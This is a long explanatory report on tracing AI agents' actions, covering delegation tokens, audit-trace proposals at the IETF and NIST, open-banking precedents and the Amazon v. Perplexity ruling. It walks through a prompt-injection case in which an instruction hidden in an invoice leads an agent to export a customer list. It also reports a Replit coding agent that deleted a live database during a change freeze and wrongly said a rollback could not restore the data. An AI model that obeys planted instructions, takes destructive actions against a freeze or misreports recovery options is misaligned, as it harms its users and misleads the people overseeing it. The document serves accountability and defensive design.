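Investigators can use the token number to find the login system's record of issuing the token. That record can show whether Dana approved the access on screen or her employer's policy allowed it automatically. Neither log contains her instruction, which she gave only to the agent.

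Delegation also helps only if the database logs the agent's name. A service can receive a token that names both the user and the agent, validate it correctly, and still log only the account.

### Five disputes about who did it

Suppose Dana says that her agent exported the list, but only her name is in the log. If she uses a cloud agent, the network address may belong to its provider, which supports her story but would also fit a thief using the same provider. The best evidence is the provider's trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent received and did, which should show whether it sent an export request at that moment. A trace with no export in it would count against Dana, but not conclusively, since she might have used a second agent. If the agent runs on her laptop, her employer may have software there that records which program opened the connection. That record won't help if the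 agent works in her own browser, because the browser opens the connection whether she or the agent is clicking.

If Dana instead exports the list by hand and blames the agent, the log line under impersonation is identical to the one in the first case. The employer therefore can't use the log to show that an employee who blames the agent is lying, nor can an honest employee use it to show that the agent was responsible.

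Delegation makes it harder for Dana to blame the agent for her own actions, provided that she can't use the agent's key herself. If the key is in a file on her laptop, she could write a short script that uses it, and the log would name her agent. The log is better evidence if the key is kept on the provider's servers. Dana could still order the export and later claim that the agent acted on its own, but the provider's copy of her instruction would show that she ordered it.

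A record that she approved this particular export on her phone would be strong evidence too, though weaker if she approves requests all day. An investigator would want to know what the screen showed her and how many other requests she had approved that morning.

The log is least helpful when the agent followed an instruction planted in a web page. Every field in the delegation line is then correct, and all of them point to Dana and her agent. To clear her, investigators need the text that the agent read. The site's owner has the page but may have changed it since, or may have shown the agent a different version from the one people see. A copy in the provider's trace, made when the agent opened the page, is more reliable.

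Even that copy shows only that the agent read the order before it exported the list. The provider could test whether the order caused the export by rerunning the same task with and without the planted text. If the agent exported the list in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text would be the likely cause. The test requires the same model and settings, which usually only the provider has, and the provider may have retired the model by the time anyone asks.

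Chains of agents spread the evidence across companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the result is a business-class ticket that the user can't cancel. The user doesn't know which of the three agents went wrong, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

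Investigators could settle it by reading the messages that each agent passed to the next and finding the first one that left out "cheap". The nested actor fields in a token can show the order of the agents but not what they asked each other to do. Each company holds its own messages, and the company at fault has the least reason to disclose them.

If Dana's agent called a second agent, which called a third, and the third exported the customer list, her employer would face the same difficulty. If all three agents used the login system, the employer could at least obtain that system's record of each token exchange. Reece (2026) writes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and only a few handovers. Some handovers may not involve such tokens. In a reply on an IETF mailing list to a proposal for auditing agents,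 Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on a cookie, an API key or a custom session token. Using Dana's expense site, which has no API, would be such a step.

The last dispute concerns an agent that ten colleagues share in a chat channel. If the agent uses the account of the person who set it up, its actions are logged under that person's name no matter who made the request. If it has its own account, none of the ten appear in the log. The chat service records who posted each message, and the agent's trace should show which message it was answering when it called the database. Together, these records usually identify one person. But if one colleague asks for the German customers and another then asks for the rest, both contributed to the export. The employer can reduce the problem by having the agent obtain a separate token for each request, in the name of whoever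 made it.

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible if her agent exceeds her travel budget or discloses something confidential while doing a legitimate job. A court or an insurer could use a good record to establish which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did, but contracts and law determine whether the user, the agent's provider or the service bears the loss. Without the record, the loss may fall on the party with the weakest evidence. Under impersonation, that could well be the user, because the log contains only the user's name.

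### Joining the instruction to the action

In most of these disputes, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction and the service has a record of the action, so someone has to match the two. Matching by time alone is unreliable when an agent sends 50 requests a second.

Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that every record of a job carry a shared trace number and a reference to the previous event. The agent would send both with its requests, either in extra headers or inside the access token. They define four kinds of record, which the table applies to the invoice attack on Dana's agent. All four rows would have the same trace number.

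| Kind of record | What it captures | Dana's example | Number | Refers back to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | 8:55: Dana writes "file my invoices" | int-001 | Nothing earlier |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | 8:57: her agent lets a second agent read her invoices until 9:30 | del-002 | int-001 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do | 9:00:00: the login system gives her agent a token for exports | auth-003 | int-001 |
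| Action | What took effect at the service | 9:00:12: the sales database exports 100,000 records | act-004 | int-001 |

An auditor who starts from the export can follow the reference back to int-001 and see that Dana had asked for something else. The authorization records matter because an agent's permissions can change during a job. The auditor can put these records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at 9:00:12, even if someone withdrew the permission a minute later.

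The four records in the table don't show why an agent that was filing invoices exported a customer list. To show that, the trace has to include the invoice. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend storing a hash, a short code calculated from the content, in place of the content each tool returned to the agent. Investigators could calculate the hash of each invoice on the company's mail server until one matched, then read the hidden instruction in that invoice. This keeps private material out of the audit records, but it works only if somebody still has the original.

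### What makes a trace trustworthy

An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Lemkin also reported that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

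A useful trace therefore requires an ordinary program to record each call as the agent makes it, without relying on the model's output for an account of what happened. This avoids the model's mistakes, but a provider that may have to compensate Dana's employer still has a reason to lose or edit an embarrassing entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring, but argue that they cannot by themselves provide non-repudiation to an outsider. They treat the agent as untrusted and call for a separate party to keep the records.

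They add two kinds of protection. Attestation ties a record to evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when the action took place. It makes it harder for a provider to pass off the output of a modified program as that of the real agent. A transparency log fixes the record's content at a point in time, and could work like this for Dana's export:

1. The auditing service signs the record of the export and calculates its hash.
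2. It sends the hash to a log run by another organization. The log accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
3. The log returns a signed receipt that shows the entry's position.
4. Months later, an investigator calculates the hash of the record again and compares it with the entry. If anyone has changed a single character, the two will differ.

The receipt shows that the record existed in that form when the log accepted it, but a provider could register a false entry and still get a valid receipt. The receipt also doesn't reveal entries that the provider never submitted.

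The best check on both is the service's own record. If the sales database logged an export at 9:00:12 and the agent's trace has no such call, either the trace is incomplete or someone else used the agent's token. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want services to record each request as they received it, not as the agent reported it. They also allow each agent's operator to keep its own store and exchange records with the operators it deals with. This avoids running a separate service but requires more trust in each operator.

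They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. The design is also meant for investigations after the event, so it would not have stopped the export.

### Rules that assume one person per account

Some industries must be able to trace actions to individuals. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity" and to verify that whoever seeks access to electronic health data is who they claim to be. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access".

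These provisions predate AI agents and don't mention them. A hospital could satisfy them by giving an agent its own identifier, but they don't plainly require one, because the text doesn't clearly say whether software counts as an "entity". If a nurse's agent reads patient files through her login, the hospital tracks both of them under her number. It would also struggle to argue that it had verified who was seeking access, since it checked the nurse's credentials while the agent was the one using them.

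The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is more explicit about shared credentials. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a unique ID for each user who can reach card data, and permits shared credentials only "when necessary on an exception basis". Even then, the company must be able to attribute every action to an individual user. The standard places similar conditions on software accounts that a person can also log in with.

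If a clerk gives her password to an agent, the log can appear to comply with these rules while defeating their purpose. It attributes every action to one named individual, as the standard asks, but the agent took some of those actions. The standard also lists what each log entry must contain: the user, the type of event, the time, whether it succeeded, where it came from and what it affected. The list doesn't separately include who authorized the action or what instruction led to it. These account rules also don't apply to cardholders' own accounts, so they don't cover a customer whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing.

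Kühlewind and Birkholz see a similar gap in payments and company accounts, where a typical log records that a payment took place but doesn't link it to what the user asked for or approved. They cite SOX, a US law on corporate financial reporting, and PSD2, the European Union's payments directive, as rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable.

### The AUDIT session at the IETF

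Kühlewind and Birkholz have been trying to start an IETF working group on these records since the spring. They circulated a charter in May (IETF, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). Later that month, Kühlewind asked for a "birds of a feather" session, an open meeting where IETF participants discuss whether a problem deserves a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

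The two published a revised architecture on 7 September, and the session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco, as Flanagan reports. The session was a step forward from July, but sessions of this kind don't approve standards.

The September draft had no working group behind it and lapses in March 2027 unless it is renewed. It lists six areas that still need specifications, including the formats of the four records and the headers that carry the trace number. Its examples use placeholder names, and services would need to agree on the details. For instance, the draft assigns a token's "sub" field to the user when the user is a person, but its sample token puts the agent there. If one service copied "sub" into its log under the first convention and another under the second, the same export would appear under Dana's name in one log and her agent's in the other.

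### NIST's project

NIST is working on the same problem from the perspective of the companies that would have to install such a system. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for reproducing them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project in February.

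They want to link each action to the agent that performed it, and each agent to a specific user. They would also track where the agent's prompts and input data came from. Tracking these sources would help most in explaining the invoice attack, because it would show that the order to export the list came from an email attachment and not from Dana. The paper doesn't include a method yet. In it, they ask the public how agents could log their actions and intentions so that nobody can secretly alter the record, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorization.

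The project would begin with agents inside companies, where the employer controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Dana's employer could use the results for its sales database, but her bank would get little help with an agent she had chosen herself. For consumers, NIST points to early work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, on giving agents credentials tied to their users' identities.

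The February paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's listing for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST drew on the public comments for its August post, then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* on 27 October (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

In mid-November the project was still at the consultation stage. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") in place of "AI". The center still calls the project "potential" and has yet to publish a draft project description, which would have to come before the working example that companies could copy.

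## Whose permission counts: bank data aggregators and Amazon v. Perplexity

A complete record of what Dana approved doesn't show whether the site's owner agreed. A bank or shop runs the computers her agent connects to, and it may not want agents there. The case is easy if Dana and the site both agree to the access, or if neither does, as when a thief uses her password. It is difficult when Dana agrees but the site refuses.

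Banks and budgeting apps argued about whose permission counts long before AI agents existed. Online shops are now having a similar argument with agent developers, and a US appeals court ruled on it in Amazon v. Perplexity in August 2026.

### Budgeting apps and bank passwords

Around 2000, companies began offering apps that showed a customer's accounts at several banks on one page. The customer gave the app her bank passwords. A data aggregator, a company that collects account data for many apps, then logged in as her and copied the balances and payments from the banks' web pages. The industry calls this screen scraping.

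The aggregator logged in with the customer's correct password, but from an unfamiliar machine, usually in a data centre. It used the same few addresses to log in to thousands of other accounts, often at night. An attacker trying stolen passwords produces much the same pattern, so a bank had good reason to block these logins. If the bank asked for a code, the app's data stopped updating until the customer supplied one. If the bank let the logins through, the aggregator's addresses became part of the customer's baseline, as a cloud agent's addresses do now.

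Banks also objected that a password lets its holder move money as well as read balances. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained that aggregators took far more data than they needed and often kept collecting it for years after customers had stopped using the app. In 2021 Plaid, a large US aggregator, agreed to pay $58 million to settle similar claims from users, who accused it of collecting more data than their apps required, through login screens that looked like their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

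Banks also had competitive reasons to keep aggregators out. In 2019 a security upgrade at PNC, a US bank, stopped many of its customers from connecting their accounts to the payment app Venmo through Plaid. PNC suggested they use Zelle, a rival service it partly owned. The upgrade may well have been justified, but PNC also stood to gain from it.

### Europe's answer: licences and certificates

German banks' standard terms used to forbid customers to enter their PINs and one-time codes on other companies' sites. This kept out payment services such as Sofort, which worked by logging in to the customer's bank. The banks defended the terms as a security measure. In July 2016 Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that the terms unlawfully restricted competition and were not a necessary part of the banks' security.

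The EU's payments directive, PSD2, settled the matter across the EU. Under Article 67, an app that reads accounts needs the customer's explicit consent, must identify itself to the bank in every session, and may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. It must also register with a national regulator. The bank can't require a contract with the app, and it needs an objective reason to treat the app's requests worse. It can still refuse an app if it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access, but it must report the refusal to its own regulator.

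PSD2 therefore took away the bank's general right to refuse access. But the customer's permission is not enough by itself, because a regulator has to approve the app's developer first.

The technical rules, in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, have applied since September 2019. In the usual arrangement, Dana would connect a budgeting app like this:

1. A national regulator registers the company behind the app and gives it a number.
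2. An approved issuer gives the company a digital certificate. The certificate contains the number, the name of the regulator and the company's role, such as reading accounts or starting payments.
3. The app connects to Dana's bank and presents the certificate, which the bank checks.
4. Dana proves her identity to the bank, not to the app.
5. The bank issues an access token, and the app uses it to fetch her data.

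The certificate does a similar job to the signatures that some web agents now send, but it also ties the sender to a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

The rules also limit an app to fetching a user's data four times a day while she is away, unless the bank agrees to more. She generally has to prove her identity to the bank again every 180 days, so an old budgeting app that Dana forgot about wouldn't keep its access for years, as an app with OAuth approval at her workplace might.

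One provision is especially relevant to agents that click through web pages. If a bank's dedicated interface for apps fails to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds, an app may presume that the interface is down. Unless a regulator has exempted the bank from providing a fallback, the app can then use the same web pages as customers do, provided that it still identifies itself. A program can therefore identify itself while screen scraping, so a bank could let a known program use its ordinary pages and keep that program's logins out of the customer's baseline.

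### The US move to tokens

US law did not require aggregators to identify themselves, so banks and aggregators negotiated. In January 2017 JPMorgan agreed to supply data to Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint, through an interface that used tokens instead of passwords. Other banks followed slowly. In its 2023 proposal for an open-banking rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that the share of attempts to access customers' data that used screen scraping fell from about 80% in 2019 to about 50% in 2022, while the share that used interfaces that worked without the customer's password grew from under 1% to 24%.

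Tokens let banks identify who was making each request, and some banks didn't like what they learned. According to an internal JPMorgan memo that CNBC reported on in July 2025, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in one month. Customers had initiated 13% of them, and the other 1.6 billion or more ran in the background. Plaid replied that customers had authorized the connections and that checking an account while its owner is away is standard practice. Both statements can be true, since Dana may have approved the connection without expecting the app to check her balance every hour. A limit like the EU's would set how often the app could check it.

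JPMorgan decided to charge aggregators for access, and by November 2025 it had signed agreements with those responsible for more than 95% of the requests. If no rule obliges a bank to admit aggregators, the bank can charge for its permission.

In 2010, Congress had given the CFPB the power to make such a rule. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act entitles consumers to their financial data, and the act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". The CFPB's rule of October 2024 would have required banks to share data with authorized third parties for free. It barred banks from letting those parties use a customer's password to access the new interfaces, and it limited each authorization to a year unless the customer renewed it. A bank's interface would have had to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month, which at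 JPMorgan's volume would still have allowed more than nine million failures.

Banks sued immediately, and in 2025 the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule. It asked, among other things, who should count as a consumer's representative. A narrow definition might exclude the company that runs Dana's AI agent. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the original rule.

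*What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal in early August 2026. The CFPB was moving ahead with lifting the ban on data-access fees, according to *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (PYMNTS, 2026). Experts quoted in August in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) predicted that either the banks or the financial technology companies would sue, depending on the fee terms. For now, a US customer's right to have an app access her bank data depends largely on what the bank and the aggregator have agreed.

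### How far the bank precedent reaches

The European rules show that identified access can work across an entire industry, even when the companies required to provide it would rather not. Apps could safely identify themselves because PSD2 stopped banks from turning them away for being competitors. Without that protection, a certificate that truthfully identified an app would have helped a bank block it.

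The precedent applies less well to AI agents because of their scale and the kind of work they do. Europe has a few hundred licensed firms of this type, and regulators can inspect them, whereas agents could number in the millions and a certificate identifies only the company behind them. Agents can also buy things, cancel purchases or export a customer list, while most budgeting apps only read data, so their mistakes usually result in a wrong figure on a screen.

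Some licensed firms do start payments. Under PSD2, the bank first refunds the customer for an unauthorized payment, then recovers the money from the firm if it was responsible. But these firms carry out an instruction the customer has just given for a stated amount. They don't read an invoice and decide what to do next, so the rules didn't need to cover prompt injection. Online shops also have no regulator that licenses the programs their customers send.

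### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Comet has an optional assistant, an agent that runs on the user's device and can browse and shop on sites where the user has logged in.

The dispute started before Comet existed. Kaba (2025) writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on Amazon's behalf, that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This made returns difficult because customers didn't control the accounts used for their purchases. Perplexity agreed to stop and, according to Amazon, to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

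In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant working in customers' accounts. Amazon says in its complaint, summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that it installed a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Kaba's letter followed on 31 October. Amazon sued on 4 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

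Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site. Perplexity's assistant, Comet, did neither. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. To sue under it for this kind of conduct, a company must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon cited the cost of tracing Comet and building defences.

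On 9 March 2026, the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against the assistant's use on Amazon. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. On that reasoning, the site's refusal overrode the user's permission. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

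### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its decision rests on the route that a request takes, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and other legal digests set out in detail. If Dana asked the assistant to buy a chair, it would work like this:

1. Comet loads an Amazon page on Dana's laptop.
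2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to the laptop.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

The three judges found that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because every request to Amazon leaves from the user's machine. They also held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity doing so by using the assistant as a tool. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers, which is what the Supreme Court has taken "access" to mean. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing them either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person and not a tool.

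Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers are hardly passive when they choose what the assistant does inside a password-protected account. The objection is serious because, although Dana decides that she wants a chair, Perplexity's model selects which listing to open and which button to press. According to a news story carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung tried out a description during oral argument that would have favoured Amazon, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

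The panel chose the narrower reading partly because the CFAA is also a criminal law. Under the principle of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

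EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. This fairly describes where the requests come from, but it is less convincing about who is in control. Control would probably matter more if the assistant worked for hours without the user watching.

### The Facebook precedent

Amazon's best authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social networks in one place, much as a budgeting app gathers bank accounts. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it used that access to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on. The court held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA from the time of the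 letter, even though users had consented.

That court compared the situation to a safe-deposit box. A woman can lend a friend the key to her box, but if he arrives with a shotgun, the bank may ban him from the building. From then on he needs permission from both her and the bank. The two cases look very similar, since Amazon had also sent a letter and Perplexity had also evaded a block.

The panel distinguished the two cases by the route of the requests. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The earlier court had also focused mostly on authorization and little on what counts as access, according to SCC Online's digest of the opinion, *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

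The panel also found no case that matched perfectly on the other side. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court had considered a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user, while Comet's assistant also clicks and buys.

The panel found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all and so did not need Amazon's permission under this law. It therefore did not decide that Dana's permission outranks Amazon's, and the 2016 rule survives. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it is not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

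### Disguise and security

Amazon's complaint that Comet disguised its agent is reasonable. Comet sent the same user agent string as Google Chrome, so Amazon had to investigate to find the agent's activity, then investigate again after Perplexity's update. A store that can't recognize an agent can't limit its orders, keep its purchases out of the customer's history, or warn its developer about a fault.

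But Amazon also told the court that a string identifying the assistant would let it block the assistant. Perplexity had little reason to identify an agent that Amazon had already said it would turn away. European banks and budgeting apps avoided this standoff because the apps had to identify themselves and the banks had to let them in, whereas Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but wants to remain free to block them.

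Amazon's security argument is mixed. Kaba cites reports from August and October 2025 that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data, and that the assistant visited an obvious phishing site and asked its user for banking credentials. He also objects that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. These risks to customers are real, but the panel found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity harm limited. If Comet had identified itself as an agent, attackers could still have hijacked it, but Amazon could have asked the customer to confirm a large order.

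Amazon's remaining arguments were commercial. It told Perplexity that the assistant might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add items to an existing delivery. The judges considered these arguments too abstract to justify an injunction, reasoning that customers who chose to use the assistant would blame it for a poor result.

### The same purchase from the cloud

The decision helps cloud agents much less. Suppose Dana orders the same chair in four ways. The last column applies the panel's reasoning to each, although the panel ruled only on the first.

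| How Dana buys the chair | Machine that contacts Amazon | Who probably "accesses" Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant clicks in her own browser | Her laptop | Dana |
| She buys it herself while an extension copies the pages she opens | Her laptop | Dana |
| A cloud agent uses her account | The provider's server | Possibly the provider |
| The provider orders it through an account of its own | Probably the provider's server | Very likely the provider |

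In the third row, the answer to the panel's first question changes because the provider's computers communicate directly with Amazon's. The provider could reply that Dana is only renting a remote computer and is still the one using it. There is some support for this in copyright law. In comments added to McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the machines.

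If that reply failed, the provider would be in Power Ventures' position. A letter from Amazon would withdraw the provider's permission, and Dana's consent would not restore it. Cooley warns that agents face greater legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and WSGR Data Advisor advises developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to the sites their tools visit.

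That advice makes legal sense, but it is bad for security. The ruling gives developers a reason to move agents from the cloud to the user's own device, where sites have the most trouble telling them from people, even if the agents do exactly what they did before.

### What Amazon can still do

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the district court. The August decision addressed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, so a fuller record could still change the outcome.

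The panel also ruled only on the two anti-hacking laws. It declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. WSGR Data Advisor lists trespass, interference with Amazon's contracts and breach of copyright-protection rules among the possible claims. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal courts in nine western states, but an appeals court elsewhere could read the CFAA differently, and the ruling has no force abroad.

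Contract law may be the larger threat to users. In a footnote, the panel wrote that its decision doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. If Dana is the one accessing Amazon, she is also the one who agreed to those terms, and Amazon could close her account for using an agent. Goldman asks whether Amazon could even sue users. He worries that people would have to check every site's conditions before an ordinary errand, but sees why the law might respect a site owner's clearly stated wishes. Competition law can override such terms, as in the German decision of 2016, though that case concerned banks acting together, not a single shop.

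The ruling also does not require Amazon to let any agent in. Amazon can keep blocking the agents it recognizes, and on the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that unauthorized agents violate the terms those customers had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the assistant.

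Amazon raised the familiar objections that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already stated that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can't see their passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison suits a company that resells meals under its own name better than it suits an agent that orders through Dana's own Amazon account, where she pays Amazon directly.

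Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the shopping experience when agents make purchases. Amazon earns money from what customers see in its store, so its motives are as hard to separate as PNC's were in 2019.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how requests reach Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact the August decision depends on.

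Meta has since added signatures to some of Muse's requests, which would address the complaint that Muse hides what it is. The signatures would also make Muse easier to block, and no US rule comparable to PSD2 requires a shop to admit an agent that has identified itself.

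## Should every agent action carry its own verifiable identity?

People who think agents should identify themselves, even at the risk of being blocked, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. When an action has serious consequences, someone should be able to trace it to a party who can answer for it.
2. An agent that looks like its user prevents this.
3. An agent identity, meaning an identifier separate from the user's that a service can verify cryptographically, makes tracing possible again at an acceptable cost.

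Therefore, agents should carry one.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. The ID could link to test results, earlier incidents and any other agents the instance has started. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that, for accountability, a unique identifier can connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it.

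South and colleagues want agents to have more than an identifier: a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. They want this for both local and cloud agents, since both can do harm.

None of these works calls for every action to carry its own identity. Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents make payments or contact real people, and say services should still admit agents without an ID. South and colleagues see no need for special authorization when an agent only searches the web. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to tell whether such schemes will be effective or practical on a large scale.

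### Authority without identity

A cinema usher can check a ticket without asking for identification. If a service can likewise check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, as Flanagan points out, then traceable actions may be the wrong requirement.

The usher can ignore names because not much can go wrong in a cinema. If Dana's agent exports the customer list at 9:00 and the list turns up on a criminal forum at 10:00, her employer will need more than proof that the agent had permission. But the sales database still doesn't need Dana's name. Her token could carry a random number that only the login system can match to her. The database would check the agent's authority, and investigators with a good reason could get her name from the login system. This accepts most of Flanagan's point, and actions can still be traced, but whoever runs the login system has to be trustworthy.

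Some newer designs deliberately avoid traceability. PACT, the protocol from Cloudflare and several browser makers, aims to keep a visitor untraceable even if the site and the party that vouched for the visitor compare records. That suits a newspaper that wants to limit how many articles each visitor reads, but it would be a poor basis for a bank transfer. Requiring traceability is therefore reasonable for actions that could do serious damage, but hard to justify for all others.

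### Isn't the user answerable anyway?

Dana, not her browser, is responsible for what she does with it, and an agent could be treated the same way. According to Schlesinger, a fraud prevention discussion at W3C, which develops web standards, considered AI agents in browsers to be "user agents", the technical term for browsers and other software that acts for a person online. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about who accesses Amazon.

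*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an IETF draft describing the system behind PACT, turns this idea into a design. An agent presents a credential on its user's behalf. If the agent breaks a site's rules, the site can reduce the access the credential gives, so the user bears the consequences without the site learning her name.

But a browser doesn't decide what to do. Dana makes the decision when she clicks "export", whereas her agent might export the list because of something it read in an invoice. Holding her responsible may settle who pays for the damage, but somebody still has to stop the agent, find the fault and warn other customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs that let an operating system restrict one program without shutting down the computer.

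Suppose a faulty update causes a shopping agent to order two of everything for 5,000 customers across 300 shops. If the shops can't tell the agent from its users, each sees what looks like about 17 careless customers. If every order includes the agent's product and version, a shop could spot the pattern within a day and block that version until the developer repairs it. The customers would also have better evidence that the mistake wasn't theirs.

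Treating the agent as Dana can also hurt her. In the basic arrangement in Schlesinger and colleagues' draft, a site can't tell from the credential whether she or the agent is using it. If the agent sends too many requests, the site may reduce her access too. This resembles the problem of the mixed login history, and the draft also allows a similar solution, in which agents have separate credentials backed by separate parties.

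Even when an agent looks like its user, investigators can sometimes tell from the provider's records what the agent did. Without a separate identity for the agent, though, they depend on records held by a company that may have caused the harm. That is a good reason to identify which product the agent is, and often which copy, but identifying the agent doesn't relieve the user of responsibility for what she asked it to do.

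### Privacy

The drawback people worry about most often is that identifiers would let sites combine what they know about a person. Flanagan gives the example of someone who is looking for a new contract and doesn't want current clients to find out. She accepts that a site can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, but warns that the information agents exchange to establish trust may reveal who the user is.

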